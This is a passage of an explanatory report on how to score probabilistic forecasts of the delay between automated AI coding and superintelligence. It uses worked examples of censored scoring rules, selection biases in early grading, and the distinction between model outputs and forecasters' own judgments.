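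Public releases can produce the opposite error. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that a lasting acceleration is visible only in the internal models. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which is a better choice for a trigger about AI's effect on research.

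Whichever proxy the record uses, forecasters should give a separate probability for the window that follows it. A's 30% is for the year after AC, so nobody should score it as a forecast for the year after a press release.

#### A range of dates and late discovery

A judge who can't settle on one start date can record the earliest and latest defensible dates and assign probabilities to the dates in that range. If a forecast gets the same score on every date, the judge can record that score. Otherwise, the judge can average the forecast's scores across the dates, weighted by probability. Picking the midpoint instead would hide the disagreement and could still put the outcome on the wrong side of a deadline.

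The clock should start when AC arrived, even if nobody recognizes this until later. In its prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and the same could easily happen with AC. If a judge concludes in February 2028 that AC arrived in October 2027, the window should start in October, even though four months of it have already passed. Starting the clock at the announcement would let companies shorten the measured delay by keeping quiet, which would make forecasts of a fast takeoff look more accurate than they were.

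Backdating creates a smaller problem for forecasts made between October and February. Someone who enters a 12-month forecast in January 2028 already knows that ASI didn't arrive in the first three months of the window, which earlier forecasters couldn't know. Scorers should mark that forecast as late and compare it only with others made at about the same time.

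## How is a forecast scored while its clock is running?

A grader can score a forecast on the part of the window that has already passed. Suppose a judge has dated AC to 1 March 2028, and ASI has not arrived by 1 November. The delay is therefore longer than eight months, and forecasters A and B gave that result different probabilities.

A gave ASI a 30% chance within 12 months of AC, and B gave it 10%. Neither gave a probability for month 8, so the grader has to infer one, here by assuming a constant hazard over the first year. A's chance of no ASI by month 12 is 70%, so by month 8 it is 0.70^(8/12), or 79%. B's is 0.90^(8/12), or 93%. The log penalties are −ln 0.79 = 0.24 for A and −ln 0.93 = 0.07 for B, so B is ahead.

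### Cut the forecast off where the observation stops

That calculation follows a principle from *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023), which is to cut the forecast off at the same point as the observation and then apply an ordinary proper score. By month 8 the grader has seen either an exact delay of up to eight months or no outcome at all. The grader should therefore keep A's probabilities for delays of up to eight months and pool the remaining 79%. How A spread that 79% over later years does not affect this score. If the original score is strictly proper, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe about the time before the cut-off.

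A simpler method that applies the log score only to outcomes that arrive before the cut-off, and gives no penalty otherwise, doesn't work. Forecasters would do best by claiming that ASI was certain to arrive within eight months, because they would receive no penalty if it didn't.

The grader could instead rescale each forecast so that its probabilities for the first eight months add up to 100%. This removes the temptation to exaggerate, but it also removes most of the disagreement between A and B. A originally thought ASI three times as likely as B did, but after rescaling, A gives a 53% chance that ASI came in the first four of the eight months, and B gives 51%.

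De Punder and colleagues compared rescaling with cutting off, using data on share prices, inflation and temperatures. Cutting off usually ruled out more forecasting methods, which suggests it makes better use of the same data.

### Four scores with a cut-off

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, apply the principle to several common scores. In the formulas below, t is the delay and c is the cut-off, both in months from the start date. F(s) is the forecaster's probability that the delay is s months or less. The density f(s) is the forecaster's probability per month around month s.

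**Log score.** The penalty is

−ln f(t) if the outcome came at t, before the cut-off;

−ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not come by c.

Measuring time in years instead of months changes the first line by the same amount for every forecaster, so once the outcome has arrived, only the differences between forecasters' scores are meaningful.

**Brier score at a horizon.** For a window of h months that closes before the cut-off, the penalty is the usual

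(F(h) − y)²,

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A window that is still open at the cut-off gets no score, *even if the outcome has already arrived*. If ASI comes in month 5, a grader working to a cut-off at month 8 should leave the 12-month forecasts out until month 12, when a failure would also have been known.

**Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).** This score adds up the Brier scores for every possible horizon, so it covers the whole forecast without anyone having to choose a window. With a cut-off, the sum stops at c:

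∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − y(s))² ds,

where y(s) is 1 if the outcome has come by month s and 0 if it hasn't. If there has been no outcome by the cut-off, y(s) is 0 throughout and the penalty is the integral of F(s)². The CRPS is in months. Without a cut-off, a forecaster who names a single date with certainty gets a penalty equal to the number of months by which it was wrong.

**Quantile score.** A quantile is the delay that the forecaster thinks has a given chance α of being long enough for the outcome to arrive. The median is the quantile for α = 0.5. Let x be the stated quantile, and replace both x and t with c if they are larger than c. The penalty is then

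α(t − x) if t is larger than x;

(1 − α)(x − t) if it isn't.

For a forecast 10% quantile of x, the penalty is 0.1 for each month the outcome falls after x and 0.9 for each month it falls before x.

Here are the scores for A and B at month 8, still with no ASI and a constant hazard:

| Score | What A and B had said | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | No ASI by month 8: 79% and 93% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
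| Brier, 6-month window | ASI by month 6: 16% and 5% | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| CRPS | Everything up to month 8 | 0.13 months | 0.01 months |
| 10% quantile | Month 3.5 and month 12 | 0.45 months | 0 |
| Median | Month 26 and later than month 36 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a tie because both medians are later than the cut-off. A grader who asks forecasters only for a median will learn nothing from the first eight months.

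A's penalties all depend on assuming a constant hazard, which A might well reject. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave each simulated takeoff from AC to TED-AI a 25% chance of being assigned a minimum length of six months, to allow for steps that the model leaves out. A forecaster who reasons this way puts less of the first year's probability in the early months. If A's chance of ASI by month 8 were 12% instead of 21%, with the 12-month figure still at 30%, the log penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.13. Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing figures for three, six and nine months as well as 12.

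### Why the score at month 8 is provisional

On 1 November, the 12-month forecasts still have four months to run. A's original figures now imply an 11% chance that ASI arrives in that time:

1 − 0.70 / 0.79 = 0.11.

For B, the same calculation gives 3%. Both figures are the old forecasts, updated only for the eight months that have passed without ASI. They aren't new forecasts from A and B, who may have learned a lot since March.

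The log score splits at month 8 just as it does at the trigger, so at month 12 the grader can add a second penalty to the one already recorded.

| Forecaster | Penalty at month 8 | Total if months 9 to 12 pass without ASI | Total if ASI arrives in months 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36 | 0.24 + 2.19 = 2.43 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11 | 0.07 + 3.37 = 3.44 |

If ASI doesn't arrive, the totals match the ordinary log scores for a 12-month forecast that fails. If it does, B's lead of 0.17 turns into a deficit of about 1.0. (The totals in the last column are higher than the 1.20 and 2.30 for an ordinary 12-month success, because they also test whether the forecaster expected ASI before or after month 8.)

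B's lead is also weak evidence that B understands takeoff better. A reader who thought A and B equally credible in March should now favour B by only 54 to 46.

The longer forecasts have barely been tested. A gave ASI a 60% chance of arriving within 36 months, and after eight months without it, A's figures still imply a 49% chance that it arrives by month 36. B's chance has fallen from 35% to 30%. The record should therefore list these forecasts as running, show the provisional score and its cut-off alongside them, and exclude that score from any average of resolved forecasts.

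### Scoring only the finished cases

Scoring only the forecasts whose outcomes have already arrived can go badly wrong, as Robert Taggart, Nicholas Loveday and Simon Louis of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology show in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated 10,000 products that each fail after a random time, six months on average. The time to failure is the sum of three random parts, and five imaginary forecasters know different amounts about them.

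Three of these forecasters use what they know as well as possible, so the one who knows most should get the best score. The other two know just as much as that forecaster but misjudge how long the remaining part will last. One expects an average of half a month and the other three months, when the true average is one month. The table shows each forecaster's average CRPS in months, where lower is better.

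| Forecaster | Only products that failed by month 4 | All products, cut off at month 6 | All products, cut off at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall pattern | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Knows one part | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Knows two parts | 0.315 | **0.232** | **0.479** |
| Knows two parts, expects failure too soon | **0.237** | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Knows two parts, expects failure too late | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

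Only about 21% of the products had failed by month 4. When the grader used only those products, the forecaster who expected failure too soon beat the one who was right, because early failures match forecasts that are biased towards early failure. When the grader used a cut-off score on all the products, the best forecaster came first.

A score called the survival CRPS has the same flaw, though it is less obvious. It includes every product, but it applies the full CRPS to those that have failed and only the part up to the cut-off to the rest. With a cut-off at two months, it also ranked the forecaster who expected failure too soon above the one who was right. The grader has to cut off every forecast at the same point, including those for products that have already failed.

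The choice of cut-off still matters for imperfect forecasters. At six months, the forecaster who expected failure too late beat the one who knew a single part, but at 12 months they narrowly lost. Both rankings are valid because the two forecasters are good over different stretches of the range. A record keeper should fix the cut-offs before the clock starts, because otherwise whoever is behind will argue for a different one.

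#### Floods and wind

Taggart and colleagues also used these scores on real forecasts from two systems at the Bureau, which predicted when rivers at eight places in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment, near Sydney, would reach flood level. The systems produced forecasts on 665 occasions between May 2024 and July 2025, each looking seven days ahead. On more than 81% of those occasions, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within the seven days, so scoring only the occasions with floods would have discarded most of the data.

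The forecasts also stopped at seven days, and in some of each system's simulations the river had not flooded by then. This doesn't affect the cut-off score, which only needs the forecast probabilities up to the cut-off. The system with 12 simulations scored better than the one with 32. Its average CRPS for minor floods was 3.29 hours, against 3.74, and it was also significantly better for moderate and major floods.

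Some simulated takeoffs in takeoff models also stall and never reach ASI. A forecaster can give "never" a 20% chance, and the grader can still score their whole forecast for the first year.

The second application was a forecast of when the wind in Sydney's Botany Bay would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. The Bureau's weather model gave a single time for each day. Taggart and colleagues used the results from 2023 to correct the model's biases and turn each time into a range, then tested the ranges on data from 2024. The average penalty fell from 6.02 hours to 2.66. They could do this because the wind had passed 15 knots on 73% of days in 2023, and they warn that rarer events would need more data. Nobody can correct takeoff forecasts this way before there have been several takeoffs.

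### Medians can be scored, but means can't

Forecasters often summarize a delay in one number. Taggart and colleagues prove that, when the cut-off is fixed, a grader can properly score a median or any other quantile, but not a mean.

For example, suppose the cut-off is month 12, and two forecasters each give an 80% chance to a delay of exactly six months. One puts the remaining 20% on month 14, and the other puts it on month 30, so their means are 7.6 and 10.8 months. By month 12 the grader will have seen either a six-month delay or no outcome, and both forecasters gave those two results the same probabilities. No score based on those results can make 7.6 the best report for one forecaster and 10.8 the best for the other. Both medians are six months, so scoring them doesn't raise this problem.

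The problem is severe for takeoff forecasts because the mean depends mostly on the slowest cases. A's figures leave a 40% chance that ASI takes more than 36 months. If those slow takeoffs last another five years on average, the mean of A's forecast is about four years. If they last another 50, it is about 22 years. If A thinks there is any chance that ASI never arrives, the mean is infinite. A's median is about 26 months in all three cases.

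A forecast that takeoff will last "about a year on average" is therefore not ready to score. If the forecaster means a median of 12 months, the chance of ASI within a year is 50%. If 12 months is the mean, a constant hazard would make that chance 63%. After eight months without ASI, assuming a constant hazard in both cases, the log penalty would be 0.46 for the median and 0.67 for the mean. Before the clock starts, the record keeper should ask which the forecaster meant and request a few probabilities or quantiles. A grader can already use A's two probabilities, which are Lifland's from the AI Futures Project.

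### When the cut-off is random

So far the cut-off has been a date chosen in advance, but a judge could also lose access to a company unexpectedly at any time. If the record shows the cut-off for every case, the grader can use the formulas above with each case's own cut-off. But a case that ends in success may have no known cut-off. For example, if SAR arrives in month 5, nobody finds out whether the judge would have kept access until month 12.

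Jonkers and colleagues solve this by averaging the score over all the cut-offs that could still have happened. The log score doesn't change. For the Brier score at a horizon of h months, let G(s) be the chance that observation lasts beyond month s. The penalty becomes

F(h)² if observation lasted beyond h without the outcome;

(1 − F(h))² × G(h) / G(t) if the outcome came at t, within h months;

and no penalty if observation stopped before h without the outcome.

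Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 30% chance within 12 months of AC, and the judge is 90% likely to still have access at month 5 and 60% likely at month 12. If SAR arrives in month 5, the ordinary penalty of 0.49 is multiplied by 0.6/0.9, giving 0.33. The judge has a 90% chance of seeing a success in month 5 but only a 60% chance of seeing a failure at month 12, and the multiplication gives them equal weight on average. The CRPS changes in the same way, with each horizon s after an outcome at time t weighted by G(s)/G(t).

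The method assumes that the time when observation stops is unrelated to the delay, given what the grader already knows about the case. If that is false, an incorrect forecast may get the best expected score. A cut-off fixed in advance meets the assumption. The grader also needs to know G, or estimate it without using the forecasts.

That last requirement matters because some existing scores take their weights from the forecast being graded. When observation stops early, they fill in the missing result with the forecaster's own probabilities. If this were done at month 8 of the 12-month window, someone who had said that ASI couldn't arrive within 12 months would get a perfect score for the whole year, including the four months that haven't happened yet. Someone who had been certain that ASI would arrive in month 10 would too.

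Jonkers and colleagues tested such scores on 1,000 simulated cases, comparing the true forecast with four wrong ones under four patterns of cut-offs. A log score with weights supplied by the forecaster ranked the true forecast second in three of the patterns. A relative of the CRPS ranked it second in two and last in another. Jonkers and colleagues' own scores ranked it first in all four. The criticized scores did too when they took their weights from the true forecast, so the problem came from letting forecasters supply their own weights.

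The pattern with the last-place result was designed to expose this weakness. Half the events happened midway through the period and half at the end, and observation usually stopped just before the midway point. A forecast that put almost all its probability on the end scored better than the true distribution, because the scoring method kept filling in unobserved dates with the forecast's own late date.

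A poor estimate of G can also do harm, though less. When Jonkers and colleagues deliberately used a wrong model of the cut-offs, the true forecast usually still ranked first on their scores, but a nearly correct rival ranked slightly ahead on one Brier score. Nobody has the data to estimate how long a judge will keep access to an AI company, so for takeoff forecasts it is better to set review dates in advance, such as every six months after the start date, and get the company to agree to them.

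## Why can the first grades mislead?

The first grades of triggered forecasts can mislead even when the grader scores every forecast correctly, because the cases that finish first aren't a fair sample. Short delays end sooner than long ones, early triggers have been observed for longer, and governments are more likely to interrupt a takeoff that looks fast. If takeoff happens only once, forecasters will also have only one result to learn from.

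### Short delays finish first

Suppose a record contains 200 forecasts whose triggers occurred at an even rate over the past 24 months. In half the cases the outcome arrives six months after the trigger, and in the other half it takes 24 months. By now 75 of the 100 short delays have ended, and none of the long ones has. The finished delays average six months, but the average for all 200 is 15.

This also distorts success rates. Suppose all 200 forecasts gave the outcome a 50% chance of arriving within 12 months, which is exactly right.

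| What the grader counts | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast that has resolved | 75 | 50 | 60% |
| Only forecasts whose 12 months are over | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The first row includes 25 successes from triggers 6 to 12 months old but no failures from triggers of that age, because their windows are still open. This makes the forecasts look too low.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Until every deadline had passed, even this forecaster seemed to underestimate how often events happen. The same effect appears in real data from Metaculus, where 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines that had not yet passed when Lehmann collected the data. Including those 35 made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent, for the same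 forecasts. Lehmann recommends counting only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, as in the second row. If forecasters have given probabilities for every date, the grader can instead use the scores with a cut-off.

Early results have already given a misleading impression of AI forecasts. Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions about when some AI event would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early, which suggests that AI was moving faster than forecasters expected. Dillon then included the unresolved questions. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and their probabilities implied that about six or more of those 11 would have resolved, but only four had. If anything, forecasters had expected too much progress, although the numbers are small and one of the open questions arguably should already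 have resolved "yes".

The error grows when many of the cases are recent. Epidemiologists see this when they estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that the error is largest while an epidemic is growing. A record of AI milestones would have a similar error if the number of companies reaching the trigger rose each year.

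Choosing only resolved cases can even give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone who hears in 2025 that the question has resolved can deduce that she didn't, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one set that researchers had used to test language models, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason.

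### Forecasts that fall as time passes

A forecaster's probability should usually drop during a window even without news. For example, A's 30% fell to 11% after eight months without ASI. The statistician Jonas Moss calls the path of such a forecast a conditional prediction curve. It gives the probability at each moment t based on what the forecaster knew at an earlier moment s, plus the fact that the event hasn't happened by t. A rational prediction curve uses everything the forecaster could know at t, so it also changes in response to news.

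For a window of h months and an original probability p, the conditional curve under a constant hazard is

1 − (1 − p)^((h − t)/h).

A grader can use it to bring an old forecast up to date before comparing it with one made later in the window.

The curve also shows why a grader shouldn't score only the last forecast before resolution. A forecaster could say 99% every day until the deadline and then switch to 0%. The last forecast would be 99% if ASI arrived during the window and 0% if it didn't, so the Brier score would be almost perfect either way. The grader can prevent this by adding up the scores for every day of the window, with no penalty for days after ASI arrives. If ASI never comes, the forecaster who said 99% then averages about 0.98 a day, while A, following the curve above, averages 0.03.

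Even a rule that is proper on paper can reward exaggeration if forecasters are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that successes pay off early and failures only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster believes 30% but cares 20% more about a score received during the window than about one received at the end. Under the Brier score, their best report is

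(0.30 × 1.2) / (0.30 × 1.2 + 0.70) = 34%.

Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on 202 Metaculus forecasters. When the forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if it was scheduled, such as an election result, but only 17.1% of the time if it could happen on any day before a deadline. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's two kinds of forecast. This doesn't prove that impatience is the cause, since people who simply expect change too soon would produce the same pattern. Grading early could hide this overestimate, because it makes events look more frequent than they are.

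### Early triggers get watched for longer

When a record of many companies is graded, those that reached AC earlier have been watched for longer. If grading happens at the end of 2030, a company that reached AC in 2028 has been watched for at least two years, and one that reached it in mid-2030 for six months. This difference would do little harm if delays were equally long whether AC came early or late. But in the simulations behind the AI Futures Model, an early AC tends to go with a short delay, so grading would mostly cut off long delays and make takeoff look too fast. Kokotajlo suspects that an early AC goes with a long delay, in which case the first grades would make takeoff look too slow.

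Medical statisticians have studied this problem in diseases with successive stages. Wang and Wells (1998), in *Nonparametric estimation of successive duration times under dependent censoring*, simulated cases with two stages, where a long first stage left less time to observe the second. The true share of second stages lasting beyond a certain length was 31%. The standard method estimated 21% when the lengths of the two stages were strongly correlated and 26% when they were weakly correlated, even though it uses unfinished cases. It assumes that cases still under observation resemble those that have dropped out, which wasn't true in these simulations.

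Wang and Wells correct for this by weighting each case. If the first stage lasted x months and the second has lasted v months so far, the case's weight is 1/G(x + v), where G(t) is the chance that observation lasts beyond month t. A case that was likely to drop out but didn't therefore also represents similar cases that did. In the simulation with strong correlation, weighting gave the correct answer, 31%, though the weighted estimates varied more from sample to sample.

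A simplified takeoff example shows how the weights work. Suppose 100 triggers occur in month 6 of a record and 100 in month 18. The outcome follows within a 12-month window in 60 of the early cases and 20 of the late ones, so the true rate is 40%. The judge can follow a random half of each group only through month 24 and the other half through month 36. The judge therefore sees all 100 early windows in full but only 50 of the late ones, with 10 successes. Counting only the windows seen in full gives 70 successes out of 150, or 47%. Each late window had a 50% chance of being seen in full, so the judge gives each of those 50 a weight of 2. This brings the total to 80 successes out of 200, or 40%.

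Weighting can't help if nobody has watched any late trigger for long enough. If the judge lost access to every company after month 24, they would have no complete late windows to count twice. Serrat and Gómez (2007), in *Nonparametric bivariate estimation for successive survival times*, ran into this limit in a trial of HIV patients who stopped treatment and later restarted it. The longest follow-up was 188 weeks, so researchers could watch someone who restarted after 136 weeks for at most 52 more.

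Records that grade everything on one date have this problem. The better solution is for forecasters to give a separate delay forecast for each possible start date. For a given start date and a grading date fixed in advance, the length of observation is constant, so it can't be related to the delay, and the scores of Jonkers and colleagues remain proper. A single figure averaged over all start dates doesn't have that protection, because the first grades will mostly test it on early starts.

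### A slowdown can hide the fastest takeoffs

A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can be tested only until a slowdown begins. The slowdown's start date is probably related to the delay, since a government is more likely to step in if AI seems to be improving alarmingly fast.

Suppose that, without any slowdown, 50 of 100 takeoffs would reach ASI in month 10 and the other 50 would take more than three years. By month 6, governments have stopped 30 of the fast ones and five of the slow ones. Of the 65 that continue, 20 (31%) reach ASI within a year, whereas 50% of all 100 would have done so without slowdowns. Scoring the stopped cases up to month 6 doesn't fix this, because no takeoff, fast or slow, had reached ASI by then.

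If the grader voids every interrupted case, a forecaster who understands the situation gets the best expected score by reporting 31%, the chance of ASI *given that no slowdown happened*. Most readers would take the forecast to mean the chance of ASI *if nobody were to slow AI development*, which is 50%.

Doctors create the same bias when they start treating patients whose condition is getting worse. The patients who remain untreated are healthier than average, so they make the untreated disease look milder than it is. *Prediction meets causal inference* describes a correction that weights each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of staying untreated. In the takeoff example, 40% of fast takeoffs and 90% of slow ones proceeded without a slowdown, so weights of 2.5 and 1.11 restore the original 50 fast and 50 slow takeoffs.

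The correction requires the doctor's decision to depend only on things the researcher can also see, such as blood tests, but a government might act on a company's secret results. The correction also requires some of the sickest patients to go untreated, and if governments stopped every fast takeoff, there would be none left to weight. For a single takeoff, scorers can at most keep the provisional score up to the slowdown and note how fast AI was improving when the slowdown began. A slowdown that stops a fast takeoff in month 6 will leave the sceptic B ahead, but that lead isn't evidence that takeoff would have been slow.

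### What one takeoff can show

If a reader initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, the reader's odds on A over B after the result should equal the probability A gave that result divided by the probability B gave it.

| Result | A's probability | B's probability | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI within 12 months of AC | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 for A |
| ASI in months 13 to 36 | 30% | 25% | 6 to 5 for A |
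| No ASI by month 36 | 40% | 65% | 13 to 8 for B |

After a year without ASI, the odds are 9 to 7 for B (90% against 70%). A success in the first year is much stronger evidence against B (10% against 30%), and it would take more than four independent failures to cancel it out. Even so, a reader who started at 9 to 1 for B would still favour B by 3 to 1 after seeing ASI arrive within 12 months.

These odds also compare only A and B. If ASI arrives in month 8, a forecaster who said 95% beats them both, and one who said 100% does better still. Whoever gave the highest probability to what happened always scores best on a single result, whether or not they had good reason to be so confident.

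One result provides almost no evidence about calibration. Under the standard definition, which Lehmann quotes, a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. One takeoff can only produce a rate of 0% or 100%. It can refute someone who said an event was certain or impossible, but it can't show that 30% was too high or too low. If A's 30% were exactly right, it would take about 20 independent takeoffs, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of A over B. If B's 10% were right, it would take about 26 to reach the same odds in favor of B.

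### When does pooling help?

Pooling 50 people's forecasts of the same takeoff still tests them against only one event. Their scores can rank them, but a mistake they all share will look like 50 separate mistakes.

Pooling milestones is more promising, since the chain from SC to SAR to SIAR to ASI contains three delays. They share causes, however. If r is higher than a forecaster thinks, all three delays will probably be shorter than forecast. When every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

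n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, ten milestones are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of milestones is worth more than two.

Dillon faced this problem with 41 yes-or-no questions about AI. The typical forecaster's figures implied that about 17 of the events would happen, but 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of so few would be only 2.5%. But a general slowdown in AI progress could have turned many answers to "no" at once, so Dillon treated the result as weak evidence that forecasters had been too optimistic.

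When milestones share a cause, a forecaster can also get ahead by gambling. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a fast one would meet nine of ten milestone deadlines while a slow one would meet only one. A forecaster who honestly gives each deadline 50% gets an average Brier score of 0.25 either way. One who bets on a fast takeoff and gives each deadline 90% gets 0.09 if it is fast and 0.73 if it is slow. The gambler's expected score is worse, at 0.41, but they have an even chance of finishing far ahead. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods so that one lucky guess can't decide the result, but a one-off takeoff doesn't allow that.

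Milestones are more informative if forecasters update between them. A forecaster who sees SC to SAR take twice as long as expected can lengthen their forecast for SAR to SIAR before that period begins. If they do this well, their next forecast is as likely to be too long as too short, and the shared cause no longer makes the results redundant. If they keep missing in the same direction after each chance to adjust, that is evidence of bias, though three delays would still be a very small sample.

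Different companies' takeoffs could add cases too, but those cases would be far from independent. The companies buy similar chips and learn from each other's research, and a single government order could stop them all. Once the first company has ASI, it may also change what happens to the rest, so the other companies' later delays may not test the same forecast.

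## Is the forecast the model's or the person's?

A published takeoff figure can be a model's output or a person's forecast, and a record should score the two separately because they can differ a lot. When the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance that ASI would arrive within three years of AC, using Lifland's estimates of its input parameters. Lifland's own forecast was 60%.

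Journalists and readers have treated four kinds of statement as the AI Futures Project's prediction:

| Kind of statement | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One detailed story of how events could unfold | *AI 2027*, in which ASI follows coding automation in about a year |
| Model output | What the model gives for one person's parameters | 43% for ASI within three years of AC |
| Filtered model output | The same, using only the runs that match new data | A median date of February 2027 for SAR |
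| All-things-considered forecast | What a person believes after allowing for what the model leaves out | Lifland's 60% for ASI within three years of AC |

News articles confused the model's forecasts with people's own within weeks of the model's release, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors. Some articles compared the most likely year given in 2025 with the date the new model produced using Lifland's parameters, and presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The two dates differ in statistic, kind of statement and person, so comparing them can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

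Even "the model's median" can mean two things. Forecasters can run the model thousands of times, drawing the parameters at random from the ranges they find plausible, and take the middle result, or they can run it once with every parameter at its median. Suppose a takeoff has two independent stages, each equally likely to take 3, 6 or 30 months. A single run with both stages at their medians gives 12 months, but the median of many random runs is 33 months, the middle of the nine equally likely combinations.

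### How the model gets from AC to ASI

In the model, "research taste" means the ability to choose experiments well and learn from them. The step from AC to SAR is short if AI already has good research taste when AC arrives and that taste improves quickly.

After SAR, AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which produces better AI with even better taste. But new ideas also become harder to find, and in Lifland's median case this effect is stronger. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years.

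Many takeoffs in the model are much faster than that. Successive doublings speed up in 38% of the runs with Lifland's parameters, and the model also includes the computing power that the company adds during takeoff. The takeoff forecast is the share of runs in which ASI arrives by the deadline, which was 26% for one year after AC and 43% for three years.

Many of the parameters are guesses, so these percentages are less objective than they look. The model tracks how good AI is at AI research and converts this only very roughly into ability at other work, so its figures for ASI are less well supported than its figures for SAR.

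### What the forecasters changed

Lifland raised the model's one-year figure from 26% to 30% and its three-year figure from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software, so Lifland raised the three-year figure much more. Another reason was that companies with vast amounts of AI labour might switch to research that needs less computing power. Lifland thought that correcting unknown flaws in the model would probably make the forecast takeoff slower, but gave this less weight.

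For the date of AC, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction, from late 2030 to mid-2032, because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. But Lifland's median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, so Lifland was not consistently more or less cautious than the model.

Kokotajlo also started from the model's takeoff forecast, with different parameters, and moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end. He described the result as a distribution "I just eyeballed", and trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of AC. Nobody can recompute this forecast from the model, so the record has to store the published figures.

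Halstead's adjustments in August 2026 are easier to reproduce because they follow stated rules. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead gave each simulated takeoff from AC to TED-AI a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. The limits stand in for AI's effect on hardware. With them, only a quarter of the takeoffs that had lasted more than ten years still do, and half of those that had lasted more than five years still do. Halstead also applied a six-month minimum with a 25% chance, which lengthens a quarter of the takeoffs that had been shorter than that.

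Halstead then reweighted the runs to match a personal forecast of when AC would arrive, which put less probability on an early date than the model's forecast did. In the model, a late AC tends to go with a long delay, so the reweighting probably lengthened the takeoff forecast a little. A grader could score the forecast with and without each rule to see which ones helped.

Subtracting a person's median dates doesn't give their median delay, just as adding median gaps doesn't give the median total. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Lifland's median dates for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but the median delay between them was about 1.25 years. Lifland's median delay from AC to ASI was two years, with a 20% chance of a delay longer than about ten years.

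### When the model is filtered on new data

Lifland and colleagues got the February 2027 date for SAR in November 2026 by leaving the model's parameter ranges unchanged and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup they had inferred from METR's report. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model's probability of that speedup had been less than 4%.

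Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, but it produces a new forecast, and the old model shouldn't get the credit if that forecast comes true. Suppose ASI arrives within 12 months of AC in 260 of a model's 1,000 runs, so the old forecast is 26%. Only 40 runs match the new evidence, and ASI arrives within 12 months in 24 of those, so the filtered forecast is 60%. If ASI does arrive within 12 months of AC, the log penalty is 1.35 for the old forecast and 0.51 for the filtered one.

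Someone might argue that the 60% was in the old model all along, since it comes from the old runs. But then the old model must also pay for having given the evidence itself only a 4% chance:

−ln 0.04 − ln 0.60 = 3.22 + 0.51 = 3.73.

The 3.22 does not apply to the filtered forecast because the people who made it had already seen the evidence. The forecast can be fairly compared only with others from about the same date.

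The choice of filter is also a new judgment. Adding the estimated speedup for May to the filter made the date later because AI's effect was growing more slowly at that point than in most of the runs Lifland and colleagues had kept. Neither filter is wrong, but whoever records the figure needs to note which one produced it.

Filtering can't repair a model with the wrong structure. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event happened, either the event was a fluke or something is wrong with the model. Suppose a reader was 90% confident in the model beforehand and thought a better one would have given the event a 40% chance. After the event, the reader should be only 47% confident in the original model. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in both the parameters and the structure but reached no strong conclusions.

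In the typical run that survived the filter, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median researcher. A grader could check this, and if AI's taste was much worse, those runs matched the speedup for the wrong reason and their dates for SAR deserve less trust.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, whereas people who expect slower progress often think it depends on things like collecting data in other fields. METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, so filtering on it can't show who is right. Davidson considers the same evidence a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. On either view, the filtered model's date for SAR has more support than its figures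 for anything later.

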